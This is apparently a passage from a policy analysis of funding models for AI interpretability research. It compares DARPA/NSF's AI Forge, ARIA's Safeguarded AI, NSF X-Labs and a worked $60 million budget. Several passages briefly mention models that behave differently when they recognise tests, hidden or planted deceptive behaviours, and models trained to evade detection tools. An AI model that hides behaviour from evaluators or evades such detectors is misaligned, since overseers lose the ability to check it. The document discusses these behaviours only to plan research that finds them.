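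Short renewable awards let a sponsor stop sooner but put a greater burden on the team. If a renewal takes as long as an NSF decision, a team with a 12-month award has to apply in the sixth month to avoid a gap in funding, with less than half a year's work to show. Five years of support would require four renewals. If each has an 80% chance of success, a student has a 41% chance of reaching the fifth year without a break. At 90%, the chance is 66%. Faster decisions would help more than shorter awards, because they reduce both the gap between awards and the delay before work starts.

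Staged awards put a small, short award before a large, long one. The US Department of Energy uses them in its Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. Phase I projects last nine months and Phase II projects three years. The department announced the call in March 2026 and 278 Phase I awards on 22 July (UW–Madison, 2026), a delay of about four months, compared with nine and a half in the NSF example. UW–Madison's five Phase I awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. The 12 Phase II awards total $159 million, about $13 million each (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

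The stages did not work as a filter in this first round. The department announced those 12 projects before the end of October 2026, when the July awards had run for about three months, so it cannot have chosen them based on the results of finished Phase I projects. One of the Wisconsin researchers hopes his team's results will support a strong application for Phase II. But like anyone on a short award, his team may run out of funding before the next decision, because its nine months end around April 2027. A sponsor of interpretability could avoid this gap by reviewing teams in the sixth month and paying them until it decides. An existing team can find out in nine months whether a detection tool beats prompting on 30 test models, but nine months is too short to recruit and train a doctoral student.

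The other drawback is the number of proposals that have to be read. The department said the call drew the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history.

A sponsor can also renegotiate milestones while a project runs, as the managers of Explainable AI did when they dropped the common tests. AI Forge plans revisions every six months. Teams that fall behind may ask for easier targets and blame the new models. A fixed rule for adjusting targets limits such bargaining. For example, a rule could require a tool to close half the gap between the share of planted behaviours that prompting alone finds and 100%. If prompting finds 40%, the tool must find 70%. If prompting finds 60% on next year's models, the tool must find 80%.

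### How ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives its programme directors freedom similar to that of DARPA's managers, went further and cancelled parts of a programme because frontier models had improved so quickly. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which does not fund interpretability, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. One group of teams would build modelling and proof tools, a single organisation would adapt frontier AI to use them, and others would apply the results.

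ARIA planned to spend £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, on the organisation in the middle. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. Shortly before applications closed in late 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was an option. The chief executive agreed, and they cancelled the competition.

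Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organisation would have developed would soon arrive without ARIA's money. The agency moved the £18 million to the tools. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published in May 2026 after taking over as director, also gives a political reason, which is that international agreement to let powerful AI operate only through verified safeguards had become less likely.

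ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of the applications work and redirected it towards cybersecurity. The original plan had relied partly on the possibility that developers would not release high-risk models openly, which ARIA says events had disproved. But it let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end, offered to consider extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress, and left the toolmakers' contracts unchanged. Under its latest call, ARIA accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, and teams work in eight-week cycles.

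ARIA could change direction cheaply because it stopped between phases, before it had made the larger awards. The applicants still lost months of work, and good teams will stop applying to a sponsor that cancels often. It is harder to say whether the decision was right, because the only account comes from ARIA and the decision rested on a forecast that companies would supply what the agency had meant to buy. An interpretability sponsor can make the same forecast for each project it funds, but it should decide beforehand who can stop a competition and on what grounds, so that the option doesn't depend on a chance remark. ARIA kept paying for theory and tools, which a new model does not make obsolete, and stopped funding the adaptation of models that companies were already improving faster than it had planned for.

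## Combining the two models: the AI Forge programme

On 1 June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, the interpretability, control and robustness programme that the AI Action Plan had recommended. They plan to revise its research questions every six months and to fund university teams for up to a year at a time. This schedule gives them regular opportunities to change direction, whereas ARIA cancelled part of Safeguarded AI after an official happened to ask whether it could simply stop.

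### How the agencies chose the problems

In January 2026 the programme brought together eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA reports that they agreed on the most pressing AI problems for national security. The agencies also drew on the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it. In June they published 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

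DARPA surveyed researchers for a year before it started XAI, but it lists no university researchers among the participants in the AI Forge workshop. It first formally consulted universities about AI Forge in June, through a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). It asked them to describe their expertise and rank the three areas by interest, but did not ask whether the agencies had picked the right challenges.

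Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager, argues that companies have the large models and computing power while universities have deep research and train the next generation, and that some research needs both. Companies also know which problems their own staff are already working on, which should help DARPA avoid paying for the same work twice. In return, DARPA promises companies a chance to help shape the tools for verifying the next generation of AI systems, though a company has good reason to prefer checks that its own models will pass.

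The June challenges for interpretability were:

1. **Causal diagnostics.** Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and turn that knowledge into tests that let an operator predict, explain and audit what the model does.
2. **Long-horizon failures.** When a system fails only after a long series of interactions, find the root cause without access to the model's internals.
3. **Automated explanations.** Build systems that explain models to different kinds of user, across text, images, audio and other sensor data, and that keep checking whether the explanations are true.
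4. **AI agents.** Trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, so that an operator can see why it took a particular series of actions.
5. **AI-run science.** Judge the scientific results of AI systems that know more than human experts, often with no right answer to compare them with.

The Dallas study would fit best under causal diagnostics, because Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model to show which features it used. DARPA also wants an operator to be able to use the mechanism to predict how the model will behave under stress, in situations the researchers haven't tried. It mentions extracting new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data as a secondary use, which is the closest the list comes to curiosity-driven research.

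None of the five challenges requires a complete account of a model. A team seeking one could apply under causal diagnostics, but it would have to present its work as a step towards a tool it can demonstrate within a year. A team working on long-horizon failures would never look inside a model, and judging AI-run science is hardly interpretability as most researchers use the term.

### From a five-page abstract to a demonstration

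Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information. Each could send only one response, so at the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, the research office gathered information from staff across the campus, according to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. Universities then join a forum whose members can apply for funding. Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the awards, and a company called GovSignals runs the website and the submission system. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives the procedure:

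1. Riverside Research sends the forum's members a call for abstracts.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council reads the abstracts and invites some teams to Pitch Day, where the lead researcher or a co-lead presents the project.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The winners work for 12 months on what the programme calls a Project Venture.
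6. Each team demonstrates its results to the council.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including NSF, the Army and US Cyber Command, but doesn't name the council's members. Applicants therefore can't tell how much to tailor a proposal to scientists and how much to military users.

Each university is limited to one abstract, so a university with strong groups in interpretability, control and robustness has to choose between them before any outside expert has assessed their ideas. If it sends more than one, the council evaluates only the first that meets the rules. University administrators, who must sign a letter endorsing the abstract, therefore do part of the selection, and they may favour the best-known professor or the topic they think is most likely to win funding. Researchers can partly get round this by joining another university's team, which doesn't use up their own university's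 place.

In return, a rejected team loses less work. It has written five pages and some supporting documents, and has perhaps travelled to a pitch at its university's expense, whereas the 14 groups that lost to Columbia had each planned a five-year institute. The agencies also want to start work quickly. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government-funded subcontract within 30 days of selection and, if not, what had delayed them. If the council took two months to choose and universities signed in one, teams could start three months after the deadline, while NSF takes more than twice that long just to decide.

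DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If that means six, or three per cycle, and half of the forum's 129 universities each submit one abstract per cycle, about one abstract in twenty would succeed. NSF funded 19% of proposals in 2025. Three awards could not cover all 15 challenges, and the council might fund no interpretability project in some cycles.

No awards or results are public yet. By 27 August 2026, the website GovSignals runs for DARPA listed the first cycle as closed, and that month it showed no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA's programme page still listed no winners on 24 October. No one outside the programme appears to have published an assessment of it. Even a team that began work in November 2026 would not demonstrate its results until about November 2027.

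### What a team gets, and on what terms

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Money | $750,000 to $3 million or more in the June announcement; at most $1.5 million, including overhead, in the first cycle |
| Computing and models | Cloud access, budgeted separately; applicants estimate how much they need |
| Length | Up to 12 months |
| Leadership | One lead researcher, who gives the project at least 20% of their time; leads and co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents |
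| Eligible institutions | US universities and military academies; companies can be subcontractors with approval, but national laboratories cannot take part |
| Results | Permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0 |

A team funded at the first-cycle cap would receive more than five times as much per year as a team on the smaller Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant, and about as much as an XAI development team. The money can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and relief from teaching. Like other one-year awards, the award suits a professor whose existing students can switch to the project and have other funding when it ends.

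The citizenship rule has softened since June, when DARPA expected to apply it to all key researchers. Under the first-cycle rules, someone on a skilled-worker visa can be the project's technical lead but not its lead or co-lead. An interpretability professor on such a visa would therefore need an eligible colleague to lead the project. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also file a justification, upload two identity documents, and get approval before the pitch stage.

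For interpretability, access to models may be the programme's most important term. DARPA says it will give university researchers frontier-scale computing and models, which could help outsiders study the most capable systems. But GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the "compute or model credits" they need, and the first cycle doesn't support teams that host models themselves. Credits for a commercial model normally give only an ordinary customer's access, which would be enough to study long-horizon failures but not to swap "Texas" for "California" inside the model, as causal diagnostics requires. For that, a team would have to rent cloud machines and run an open-weight model, unless a company agreed to open up its own. The agencies could clarify this by stating, for each challenge, whether teams will be able to read and change a model's activity.

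The licensing rule should help other researchers rerun a tool against a strong baseline, and it lets companies adopt the tool without negotiating. It also lets developers see what the tool looks for, which makes it easier to train a model to evade it, even by accident. The agencies could publish the tools and keep the test models sealed, as NIST did in TrojAI.

### Five interpretability challenges become two

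By 25 November 2026 the website listed the second cycle's challenges, which appear in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. There are now nine instead of 15, in four areas, because the agencies have added one called AI assurance. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Judging by the titles and the question that introduces each area, the old list maps onto the new one roughly like this:

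| June challenge | Nearest second-cycle challenge |
|---|---|
| Causal diagnostics | "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability" |
| Long-horizon failures | "Establish Causal Accountability" |
| Automated explanations | None |
| AI agents | None under interpretability |
| AI-run science | "Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise", under AI assurance |

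DARPA's stated reason for regular revisions is that AI research changes quickly. But the first revision came before any project had published a result, so the teams' findings can't have prompted it. Perhaps the agencies thought 15 challenges were too many for a handful of awards.

The change looks sensible for a one-year project. The published procedure has no step for changing a running project's task, so a revision affects only the next round of applicants. The new titles also keep the core of the June list, since causal diagnostics included both predicting failures and tracing their causes. Neither title names a method, so a team could apply with circuits, probes or black-box tests, and the Air Force's experience suggests that broad topics get more out of applicants than narrow ones. Moving AI-run science to another area is an improvement because it never belonged with interpretability.

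Continuing a project into the second year can be difficult. A team that won a first-cycle award to automate explanations might, after 12 months, have software that works on text but needs two more years to handle images and audio. No second-cycle challenge matches that work. The team could recast its software as a way to predict failures, but a team that does this every year may drift away from the question it was best placed to answer.

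Three of the five June challenges have a recognisable successor on the new list. If every revision kept that share, a challenge would have a 13% chance of surviving the four revisions between a team's first application and its application for a third year. This estimate is rough, because one revision is weak evidence of a rate and a new programme probably changes most at the start. But even if 85% of challenges survived each revision, the chance of surviving all four would be only about half.

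The agenda therefore seems stable enough for tools that a team can finish in a year, but not for work that takes three. That includes most ambitious interpretability research, as well as building test models and keeping them up to date. The agencies could fix this while still revising the list by letting a team with a good demonstration continue on its original challenge for another year or two, whatever the new list contains.

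The calendar may be slipping. GovSignals announced that the next schedule would appear on 23 October, and its website still showed that notice a month later. A delay of a few weeks matters little to a professor with several grants, but someone whose students depend on the next award would have to plan around it.

### What is missing from the combination

AI Forge is a joint programme, but most of its design comes from DARPA. The sponsors choose the problems, the awards are short, and the teams have to demonstrate something at the end. NSF takes part through its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which aims to speed up emerging technologies. The directorate's head, Erwin Gianchandani, describes the programme as a way to link companies, universities and the needs of the intelligence agencies. Much as with an NSF grant, universities lead the work, choose their own methods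 and publish the results, and a rejected team can revise its idea and try again. The published steps do not include review by outside academics, NSF's best-known practice.

The agencies have left out one useful part of each model. They have dropped the fixed test from DARPA's model. DARPA asks for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", but it has published no baseline, test models or pass mark for any interpretability challenge. It says it will measure success partly by whether the programme creates a lasting partnership with shared tools and standards, which could happen even if the tools worked badly. Riverside Research may write targets into individual subcontracts, but without a common test the council will see polished demonstrations on different problems and have trouble comparing them, much as XAI's managers did. DARPA warns that automated explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful",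 and a live demonstration is a poor way to detect this.

The agencies are unusually well placed to supply a test, because NIST, which houses CAISI, built TrojAI's sealed models, and IARPA, which ran TrojAI, is one of the sponsors. For "Establish Causal Accountability", they could plant the cause of a failure in a set of models, keep those models secret, and score each team on whether it finds the cause, giving it the same budget as an auditor who can only send prompts. Twelve months would be enough to run one such test halfway through and another at the end.

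The agencies have left out the part of NSF's model that lets researchers propose their own questions. A team whose idea falls outside the nine challenges has to wait for a revision or apply to NSF's ordinary programmes. This omission may be reasonable, since those programmes exist, but they fund fewer projects than they used to. Applicants also can't use AI Forge to raise problems that the companies and agencies at the January workshop may have missed.

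The programme has no planned route beyond 12 months either, except to apply again. DARPA hopes that successful projects will reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest in the same research. But DARPA itself says these problems offer companies no quick commercial return, and a good demonstration won't by itself create one. The plan could work for a cheap tool that a company can add to its existing tests, or if the military refused to buy systems that hadn't passed such tests. But an unfinished theory of how models compute has no obvious buyer in either case.

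### NSF X-Labs: a year's trial before a large award

NSF also combines the two models in X-Labs, which does have a route to funding beyond the first year. The programme launched in 2026 and will put $1.5 billion over ten years into independent research teams that have to meet milestones. According to NSF, a team can spend up to $1.5 million, the same as AI Forge's first-cycle cap, in a preparation phase of nine to twelve months. If it passes a go/no-go review, it can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and then apply for further support.

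| | AI Forge | X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The agencies, after consulting AI companies | NSF sets a topic, and each team defines its own mission within it |
| Who writes the milestones? | None published | The team, with NSF's agreement |
| When does the sponsor check? | At a final demonstration | Every quarter, with a go/no-go review near the end of each phase |
| What can follow the first year? | A new application in a later cycle | Two to three years at up to $50 million a year |
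| Who can lead? | US universities and military academies | Any eligible US organisation, if the team becomes independent by the second phase |

At the maximum rate, $1.5 billion would pay for 30 laboratory-years of work, such as ten laboratories for three years each, so NSF has to choose carefully. Zhang (2025) reports in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that Rebecca Chmiel, an NSF programme official, said the agency would pick two to four teams per topic for the first phase and keep one or two. At that time NSF called the initiative Tech Labs.

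Every milestone in the first phase needs a deadline, a payment and an exit criterion that NSF can check. NSF schedules payments quarterly and pays only after it accepts the work. Teams must also propose small, medium and large budgets for the next phase, so NSF can see what extra money would buy. NSF begins the go/no-go review around the last quarter of the first phase and tells teams the criteria by the time it starts. A team should therefore still have funding for at least part of its wait for the decision, an advantage that one-year AI Forge projects lack.

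NSF also lets teams ask to renegotiate their milestones when technology changes. An interpretability team would almost certainly need this option. A rule tying the target to what prompting alone can do would limit bargaining in these renegotiations too.

The most unusual condition is independence. Before the second phase, a team must show that it can make decisions in "days not weeks" and can spend its money, hire people, set salaries and change its technical approach without permission from a parent institution. It must also own its inventions, and its senior staff must normally work for it full time. Few university laboratories could meet these conditions without leaving the university, although a university can host a team during the first phase. For interpretability researchers, the freedom to set salaries might be worth leaving a university for, because it would let a publicly funded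 laboratory compete for researchers who now work at AI companies.

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress think tank, proposed a similar scheme in August 2025, in which 25 laboratories would each get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. He told Zhang that scientists who have to think about their next grant every year or two drift towards short-term work. He acknowledged that choosing the right team matters more when awards are this large, and that NSF has to supervise the teams without interfering. He would like to see the model applied to basic research. NSF's version gives teams less time to show results than his would, because they face their first go/no-go review within the first year.

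So far, interpretability researchers have had nothing to apply for. NSF named AI as a possible topic in December 2025, but the first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and it mentions AI only as a tool for processing images from the instruments. NSF promised to announce more topics.

Even if NSF chose AI, it would still exclude technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most AI research, possibly including interpretability, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all fund. But NSF could also apply the rule to the specific technology a team proposes. A team that wanted to certify AI systems for military use could then cite DARPA's argument that companies underfund the problem. A team that proposed a better sparse autoencoder would have a much weaker case, and NSF also excludes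 incremental improvements.

An ambitious team might do better under this rule than a pragmatic one, because few companies are likely to pay for a complete account of a model when partial tools meet their needs. But it would have trouble with the milestones, because NSF expects a technology that others can build on, not only papers and datasets. The team would have to find something it could deliver within a year that NSF could accept or reject, and Gao's strictest tests can't yet serve that purpose.

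## Matching the funding model to the goal: a worked budget

AI Forge and X-Labs both mix the two funding models. A sponsor who wanted something simpler might set milestones for pragmatic interpretability and give open grants for ambitious interpretability. That rule sounds sensible, but it depends on four assumptions:

- Outsiders can test a tool, but they can't test an understanding of a model.
- Deadlines help people who have a clear target and hold back people who are exploring.
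- Sponsors know which tools they need, and researchers know which basic questions to ask.
- Small groups following their curiosity produce the deepest understanding, so small grants suit them.

### Testing the assumptions

Tools are easier to test than explanations, because a sponsor can score a detection tool on planted behaviours but has no usable pass mark for a complete explanation. This justifies testing tools strictly but not managing the work closely, since a grantee can take a strict test as easily as a DARPA performer can. For example, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences has designed an interpretability competition in which "blue teams" must find deceptive behaviour in language models without knowing about it beforehand. Its grantees meet its staff during their projects, but these meetings "are not evaluative", according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*.

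The assumption about deadlines is only partly right. In Manso's theory, the threat of losing funding pushes people towards familiar methods, and a deadline for results need not carry that threat. Pragmatic work also needs room to explore. The pragmatists' main example, in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested revealed misbehaviour, came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores freely.

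That example also suggests that sponsors may not know which tools they need. An official could hardly have asked for a way to suppress test awareness before models began to recognise tests. The Air Force gained more from small firms when it let them propose their own technologies, and the Explainable AI team that turned its work to finding hidden backdoors was pursuing a use that DARPA's call hadn't mentioned. Sponsors do know things that researchers don't, such as what a military certifier would accept as evidence, so they are better placed to name a problem than to choose its solution.

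The last assumption, that small groups suit ambitious work, is doubtful because such work can be too expensive for them. The Dallas study needed far more people than an $800,000 NSF grant can support. Some ambitious research is cheap to run, such as ARC's work on tiny networks, but Gao's next goal, an interpretable version of GPT-1, would require people who can train models as well as people who can analyse them.

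### The case for managing ambitious work

Caleb Watney's Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most prominent case for a large, coordinated effort. Watney (2023) told Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that existing grant programmes were far too modest for interpretability. He suggested an effort as large as the Human Genome Project to map the internals of the most advanced AI systems, though he called the analogy imperfect.

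The analogy with the genome project is weakest on planning, which matters most to a manager. When that project began, biologists knew that the genome had roughly three billion letters, and they had a working method for reading short stretches of it. Managers could divide the work among laboratories and count how much remained. Interpretability managers have no such count, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. A manager who launched an interpretability programme on that scale in 2024 might well have built it around sparse autoencoders, which Neel Nanda's team gave a lower priority the following year.

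In *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), its proposal for the national AI research plan, IFP acknowledges that the field hasn't agreed on which methods will work. It therefore wants defence and intelligence agencies to specify what they need from an interpretable model, then offer prizes for tools that meet the specification or promise in advance to buy them (an advance market commitment). Researchers could use any method, and the government would pay only for success.

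This arrangement has two problems. First, a university laboratory has to pay salaries long before it wins a prize, so companies with their own money would have an advantage unless someone also gave grants. Second, in its submission on the AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) recommended prizes for technical fields where a sponsor can specify a clear goal, but one of its proposed prizes is for "neural network decomposition", the splitting of a model into understandable parts. A sponsor can specify a clear goal for finding planted behaviours, but not yet for decomposing a large model.

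*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, provides some support for larger programmes. It asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 on how much each would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

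| Area | Importance | Progress likely with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3 people) | 3.50 (4 people) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8 people) | 4.00 (7 people) |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that deep understanding of models probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. The ratings are consistent with that, but they come from very few people. If one of the four people in the top row had rated progress two points higher, the two areas would have tied. The low score shows only that $10 million over two years may be too little, which is as consistent with the need for a long series of grants as with the need for a managed programme.

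Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), offers a different rule. He would choose the funding mechanism by how mature a technology is:

- For fundamental questions, NSF would make fast grants, such as EAGER.
- Where clear technical milestones are possible, the government would support independent teams built around one problem, and would promise to buy the result.
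- For riskier and more ambitious programmes with military uses, DARPA and IARPA would run the work.

His memo covers AI security in general, so the rule isn't specific to interpretability. Applied to interpretability, it would give ambitious work to DARPA as often as to NSF, and it would fund basic science through some of NSF's shortest awards. Kraprayoon supports the fast grants with the figure that more than 10% of projects under an earlier NSF programme led to transformative results, which is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary grants. He also worked on the IAPS survey, so the two recommendations aren't independent.

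A project's maturity seems a better guide than whether it is ambitious or pragmatic, because maturity separates ambitious projects that need a manager from those that don't. Once someone has fully explained a small language model and the main obstacle to explaining a larger one is labour and computing, a manager could divide up the work as the genome project did. Until then, a manager would have to guess which method will scale. DARPA's managers also typically leave after three to five years, and a programme's results may take longer.

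### What researchers asked the government for

Interpretability researchers put access to AI models ahead of the choice between milestone-driven and investigator-initiated funding. David Bau, who directs NDIF, and three colleagues wrote to the government while it was preparing the AI Action Plan. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), they asked for sustained funding for projects like NDIF, computing power reserved for interpretability, a standards group at NIST, and grants for new techniques. They complained that research on "reasoning" models had concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own.

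They propose that American companies keep their parameters secret but let researchers run experiments on the models inside a secure system like NDIF. The company could watch what researchers do and limit how much data they take out. Researchers could then read and change a commercial model's activity, which AI Forge's "model credits" probably don't allow. The proposal would benefit Bau's own facility and perhaps Goodfire, an interpretability company that his co-author Tom McGrath co-founded. Their argument for access is still sound, because the "Sacramento" experiment is impossible without that access.

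Anthropic's top request to the government was continued research funding, particularly for mechanistic interpretability, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) asked agencies to back high-risk, high-reward projects in interpretability and related areas.

Not every organisation that works on AI safety gives interpretability such priority. *Response to OSTP RFI*, IAPS's advice on the national research plan, does not name it in any of its four main goals. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the AI Action Plan's proposal for what became AI Forge, but hoped it would also cover subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between many AI agents.

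FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the most detailed memo on interpretability alone, asks Congress to support the field through grants, prizes, tax credits and purchase commitments, but doesn't match these mechanisms to particular goals. It also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. That would give companies a reason to adopt good tools, a reason that AI Forge doesn't provide. Agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, which FAS acknowledges is difficult at present.

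The evidence suggests that the sponsor should name a problem when it knows the users better than researchers do, and that researchers should almost always choose the method. The sponsor should attach consequences to a hard test wherever an evaluator can build one. Where nobody can, the sponsor needs patience and an outside panel, whatever the legal form of the award.

### Sixty million dollars over five years

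A funder with $60 million for university research on interpretability might first divide it almost equally among a $20 million institute, 25 three-year grants of $800,000 and 13 one-year projects of $1.5 million. That leaves only $500,000 for everything else, including the tests. Dropping two projects would leave $3.5 million, or $700,000 a year for five years, which should pay a small independent team to build sealed test models and keep the baselines up to date.

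| Part | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One institute | $20 million | $4 million a year for a shared agenda, as much per year as 15 of the grants |
| 25 three-year grants | $20 million | $267,000 a year each |
| 11 one-year projects | $16.5 million | Teams that already have staff |
| Evaluation | $3.5 million | Sealed test models and baselines |

The 25 grants are of normal size by the standards of private funders. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a grant of $737,000 over two years for research led by Atticus Geiger, plus course materials and a mentorship programme. That is almost 40% more per year than each of the 25 grants. One-year projects cost far more per year. Granted AI estimates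 that an AI Forge award of $750,000 to $3 million can support a postdoctoral researcher, several students, computing and travel.

The ambitious money would go mainly to the institute, and the grants would cover both kinds of work. The institute should have one hard problem, such as fully explaining a series of increasingly large networks. Otherwise it could resemble NSF's science centres, which IFP describes as "collections of individual projects stapled together". The institute could support two competing approaches to its problem, perhaps ARC's estimates from the weights and Gao's small circuits, and hold back a year's funding, $4 million, for ideas that emerge after it begins. If the winning team can't explain why its agenda needs permanent engineers or a lot of computing, the funder would do better to make 25 more grants.

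The timetable below starts when the first awards begin, about ten months after the first call for grant proposals. The funder starts nine grants immediately and eight in each of the next two years. It starts three one-year projects immediately and two in each later year.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 3 | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Staff in place, agreed tests of an explanation | Accounts of some small networks, and a first attempt at a larger one | A method that works on progressively larger networks, or good evidence that it doesn't |
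| Grants | New students at nine teams, few or no papers | Nine finished, first papers from eight more | All 25 finished |
| One-year projects | 3 tools tested | 7 tools tested | 11 tools tested |
| Evaluation | First sealed models and baselines | New models, with one old model kept for comparison | A public archive of retired test models |

A funder who has to show results within a year would have only the three tools to present. This could make the one-year projects look like the best part of the plan just because they finish first.

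Most of the 11 tools will probably fail. If a third of them can find 70% of planted behaviours, and the rest add nothing to prompting, about four should pass a test that requires 17 correct out of 30. Roughly one in ten of those passes would be due to luck. If only a tenth of the tools are that effective, nearly a third of the passes would be due to luck. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test on fresh models before a government agency relies on any tool.

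The grants are harder to score, but they are the part of the plan most likely to produce something the funder hadn't thought of. They can also reach people whom AI Forge excludes by requiring project leaders to be citizens or permanent residents. Yu, a researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, says many professors, especially those with Chinese backgrounds, depend more on NSF because its terms are more neutral. Many of them recruited nobody the previous year.

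Political risk affects the parts differently. In addition to the White House's requested cut to NSF, the White House budget office has proposed giving political appointees the final say over scientific funding, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. A funder can protect the grants from budget cuts by paying them in full at the start. An institute is more exposed because it usually receives yearly instalments, and paying for it in advance would take a third of the budget at once.

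### If decisive AI systems are three or fifteen years away

The best split depends on when the funder expects decisive systems, meaning AI so capable that an undetected fault could do irreversible harm. FAS contrasts estimates that researchers need five to ten years to understand models reliably with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027, and concludes that the government should speed up the research. A funder who believes those forecasts could also decide to buy whatever will be ready in time. The government's planning period falls between these two timelines. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government asked for research priorities for the next three to five years, especially in areas that industry is unlikely to fund.

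| | Within three years | No firm view | About fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | None | One ($20 million) | One ($20 million) |
| Grants | 10 three-year grants ($8 million) | 25 three-year grants ($20 million) | 24 five-year grants ($32 million) |
| One-year projects | 24 ($36 million) | 11 ($16.5 million) | 3 ($4.5 million) |
| Evaluation, computing and model access | $16 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

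With three years left, the projects should run in two rounds of 12, so that all finish by the end of the second year and developers have a year to adopt the tools that passed. A five-year institute would finish too late. The extra money for computing and access could expand NDIF or pay for a secure system like the one Bau and colleagues want companies to join. There may not be 12 good teams with staff free to start at once, in which case the funder should shrink the first round rather than fill it with weak proposals. The ten remaining grants guard against a wrong forecast and should go to groups that can start without hiring and that want to explain one dangerous behaviour fully, since a tool that nobody understands may stop working on a new kind of model.

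With fifteen years, a tool for today's models has little lasting value, and the funder can wait for slow results. The grants keep the same yearly rate but run for five years, with a lenient review in the third. Nanda's team would probably object to cutting the projects to three, because it recommends short feedback loops even if AGI is 20 years away. Three projects would keep the tests in use, and researchers on the long grants should apply the same tests to their work whenever the subject allows. Gao expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, which is a good reason to spend more on learning why methods work.

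A funder with no firm view should care about which commitments it can undo. Under the middle plan, it commits $32.4 million in the first year to the institute, nine grants, three projects and a year of evaluation. If it delays the institute by a year, it commits only $12.4 million and keeps $47.6 million to redirect once the first three tools have been through the test. The institute would then finish in year six. The delay seems worthwhile for a funder that thinks both forecasts are plausible, particularly because the first year's results may show which approaches deserve an institute.

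### Choosing model, length and check together

The same reasoning gives a starting point for a sponsor with a different budget or a single goal.

| Goal | Funding model | Award length | Check to use | Warning sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that finds hidden behaviours in current models | Milestone-driven, with any method allowed | One year, with a further year for tools that pass | Sealed test on 30 models, including a comparison with prompting alone | Tools pass only on models that the evaluator trained in one particular way |
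| New uses for interpretability | Investigator-initiated, with fast decisions | One to two years | Comparison with a simple method that someone else has tuned | Most winners apply the same method to slightly different models |
| A full explanation of one dangerous behaviour | Investigator-initiated, with tests agreed at the start | Three years | Predictions about unseen inputs and interventions | The share of inputs that the explanation covers stays flat for a year |
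| A complete account of small models | Institute award or long grants | Five years, with a lenient first review | Outside panel, plus the same explanation tests on a larger network each year | Leaders can defend a project only by citing its past papers |
| A complete account of a frontier model | Managed programme, but only after a method has worked on progressively larger models | Five years or more, in stages | The previous stage's tests, repeated on a model ten times larger | Managers count features without an estimate of the total |
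| Shared test models and computing | Managed by the sponsor | Five years, with new models every year | Time from a major open-weight release to the first outside experiment | Researchers mostly ask for models that the facility can't run |
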